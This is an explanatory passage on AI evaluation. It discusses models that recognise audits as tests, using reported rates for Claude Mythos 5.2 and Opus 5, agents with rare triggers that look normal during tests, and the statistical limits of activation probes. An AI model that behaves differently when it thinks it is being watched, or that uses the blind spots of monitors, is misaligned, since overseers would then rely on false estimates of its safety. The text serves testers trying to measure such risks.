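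Anthropic has tried to detect evaluation awareness from activity inside its models, as described in the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator examines the model's internal activity during each audit session, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of its audit sessions, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

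The missing figure can matter a great deal. Suppose the refund agent fails 10 of 1,000 tests, awareness of being tested influenced its choices in 430 of them, and all 10 failures are among the other 570. The observed failure rate is 1%. Without that awareness, the rate would be 1.8% if the agent failed the 430 tests as often as the other 570, and 44% if it failed all 430. The tester could narrow this range by rerunning those 430 histories without the signs of testing.

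### What access to the model's internals adds

A tester with access to the model can record its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) as well as its actions. Santos-Grueiro points out that testers can use this record to tell apart two agents that behave identically in tests, if the agents' internal computations differ during those tests. But if an agent computes nothing unusual until the trigger appears, its activations during the tests may look normal too. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current methods can guarantee safety.

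One way to use activations is to train a probe, a classifier that predicts from them whether some condition holds. For example, a probe might predict whether the model regards the current situation as a test. Srivastava defines the quality of a probe as

γ = α₁ + α₀ − 1

where α₁ is the share of sessions with the condition that the probe flags (its sensitivity), and α₀ is the share of sessions without the condition that it correctly leaves alone (its specificity). A perfect probe has γ = 1, and one that guesses at random has γ = 0. As with a judge model, the tester can correct the flagged share q for false alarms and missed cases. The estimated share of sessions with the condition is

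(q − (1 − α₀)) / γ

Suppose a probe has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so γ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is 0.85, and it flags 585 of 10,000 real sessions. The estimated share of sessions with the behavior is then (0.0585 − 0.05)/0.85, or 1%. About 90 of the flags are correct and 495 are false alarms. If γ is halved, the tester can need about four times as many sessions for the same precision.

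The tester also has to know the probe's accuracy precisely. If the specificity were really 94%, the probe would flag 6% of sessions even for an agent that never had the condition, and the tester would conclude that the condition was present 1.2% of the time. For a one-in-a-million trigger, even a specificity of 99.9% would produce about a thousand false alarms for every real case. Measuring accuracy this precisely takes many sessions in which the tester already knows whether the condition is present, and these are hard to get for a trigger that nobody has seen.

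Srivastava also gives a formula for the harm an agent does when its trigger is active, but the formula fails for rare triggers. Suppose the trigger is active in 1% of sessions, and the agent always causes harm in those sessions and never in others. With a probe that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the formula gives an average harm of about 9% for sessions with the trigger, but the correct figure is 100%. Srivastava uses this formula to calculate how many sessions a tester needs to estimate the total risk, so that calculation doesn't provide a guarantee.

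A probe can still help a tester decide which sessions to read. In the example with 585 flags, a tester who reads only the flagged sessions would find about 90 of the 100 in which the condition was present and skip the 9,415 unflagged ones. The tester should run the probe on real sessions or close copies of them, because even a perfect probe can't show how often a trigger occurs in real use if it is run only on artificial tests.
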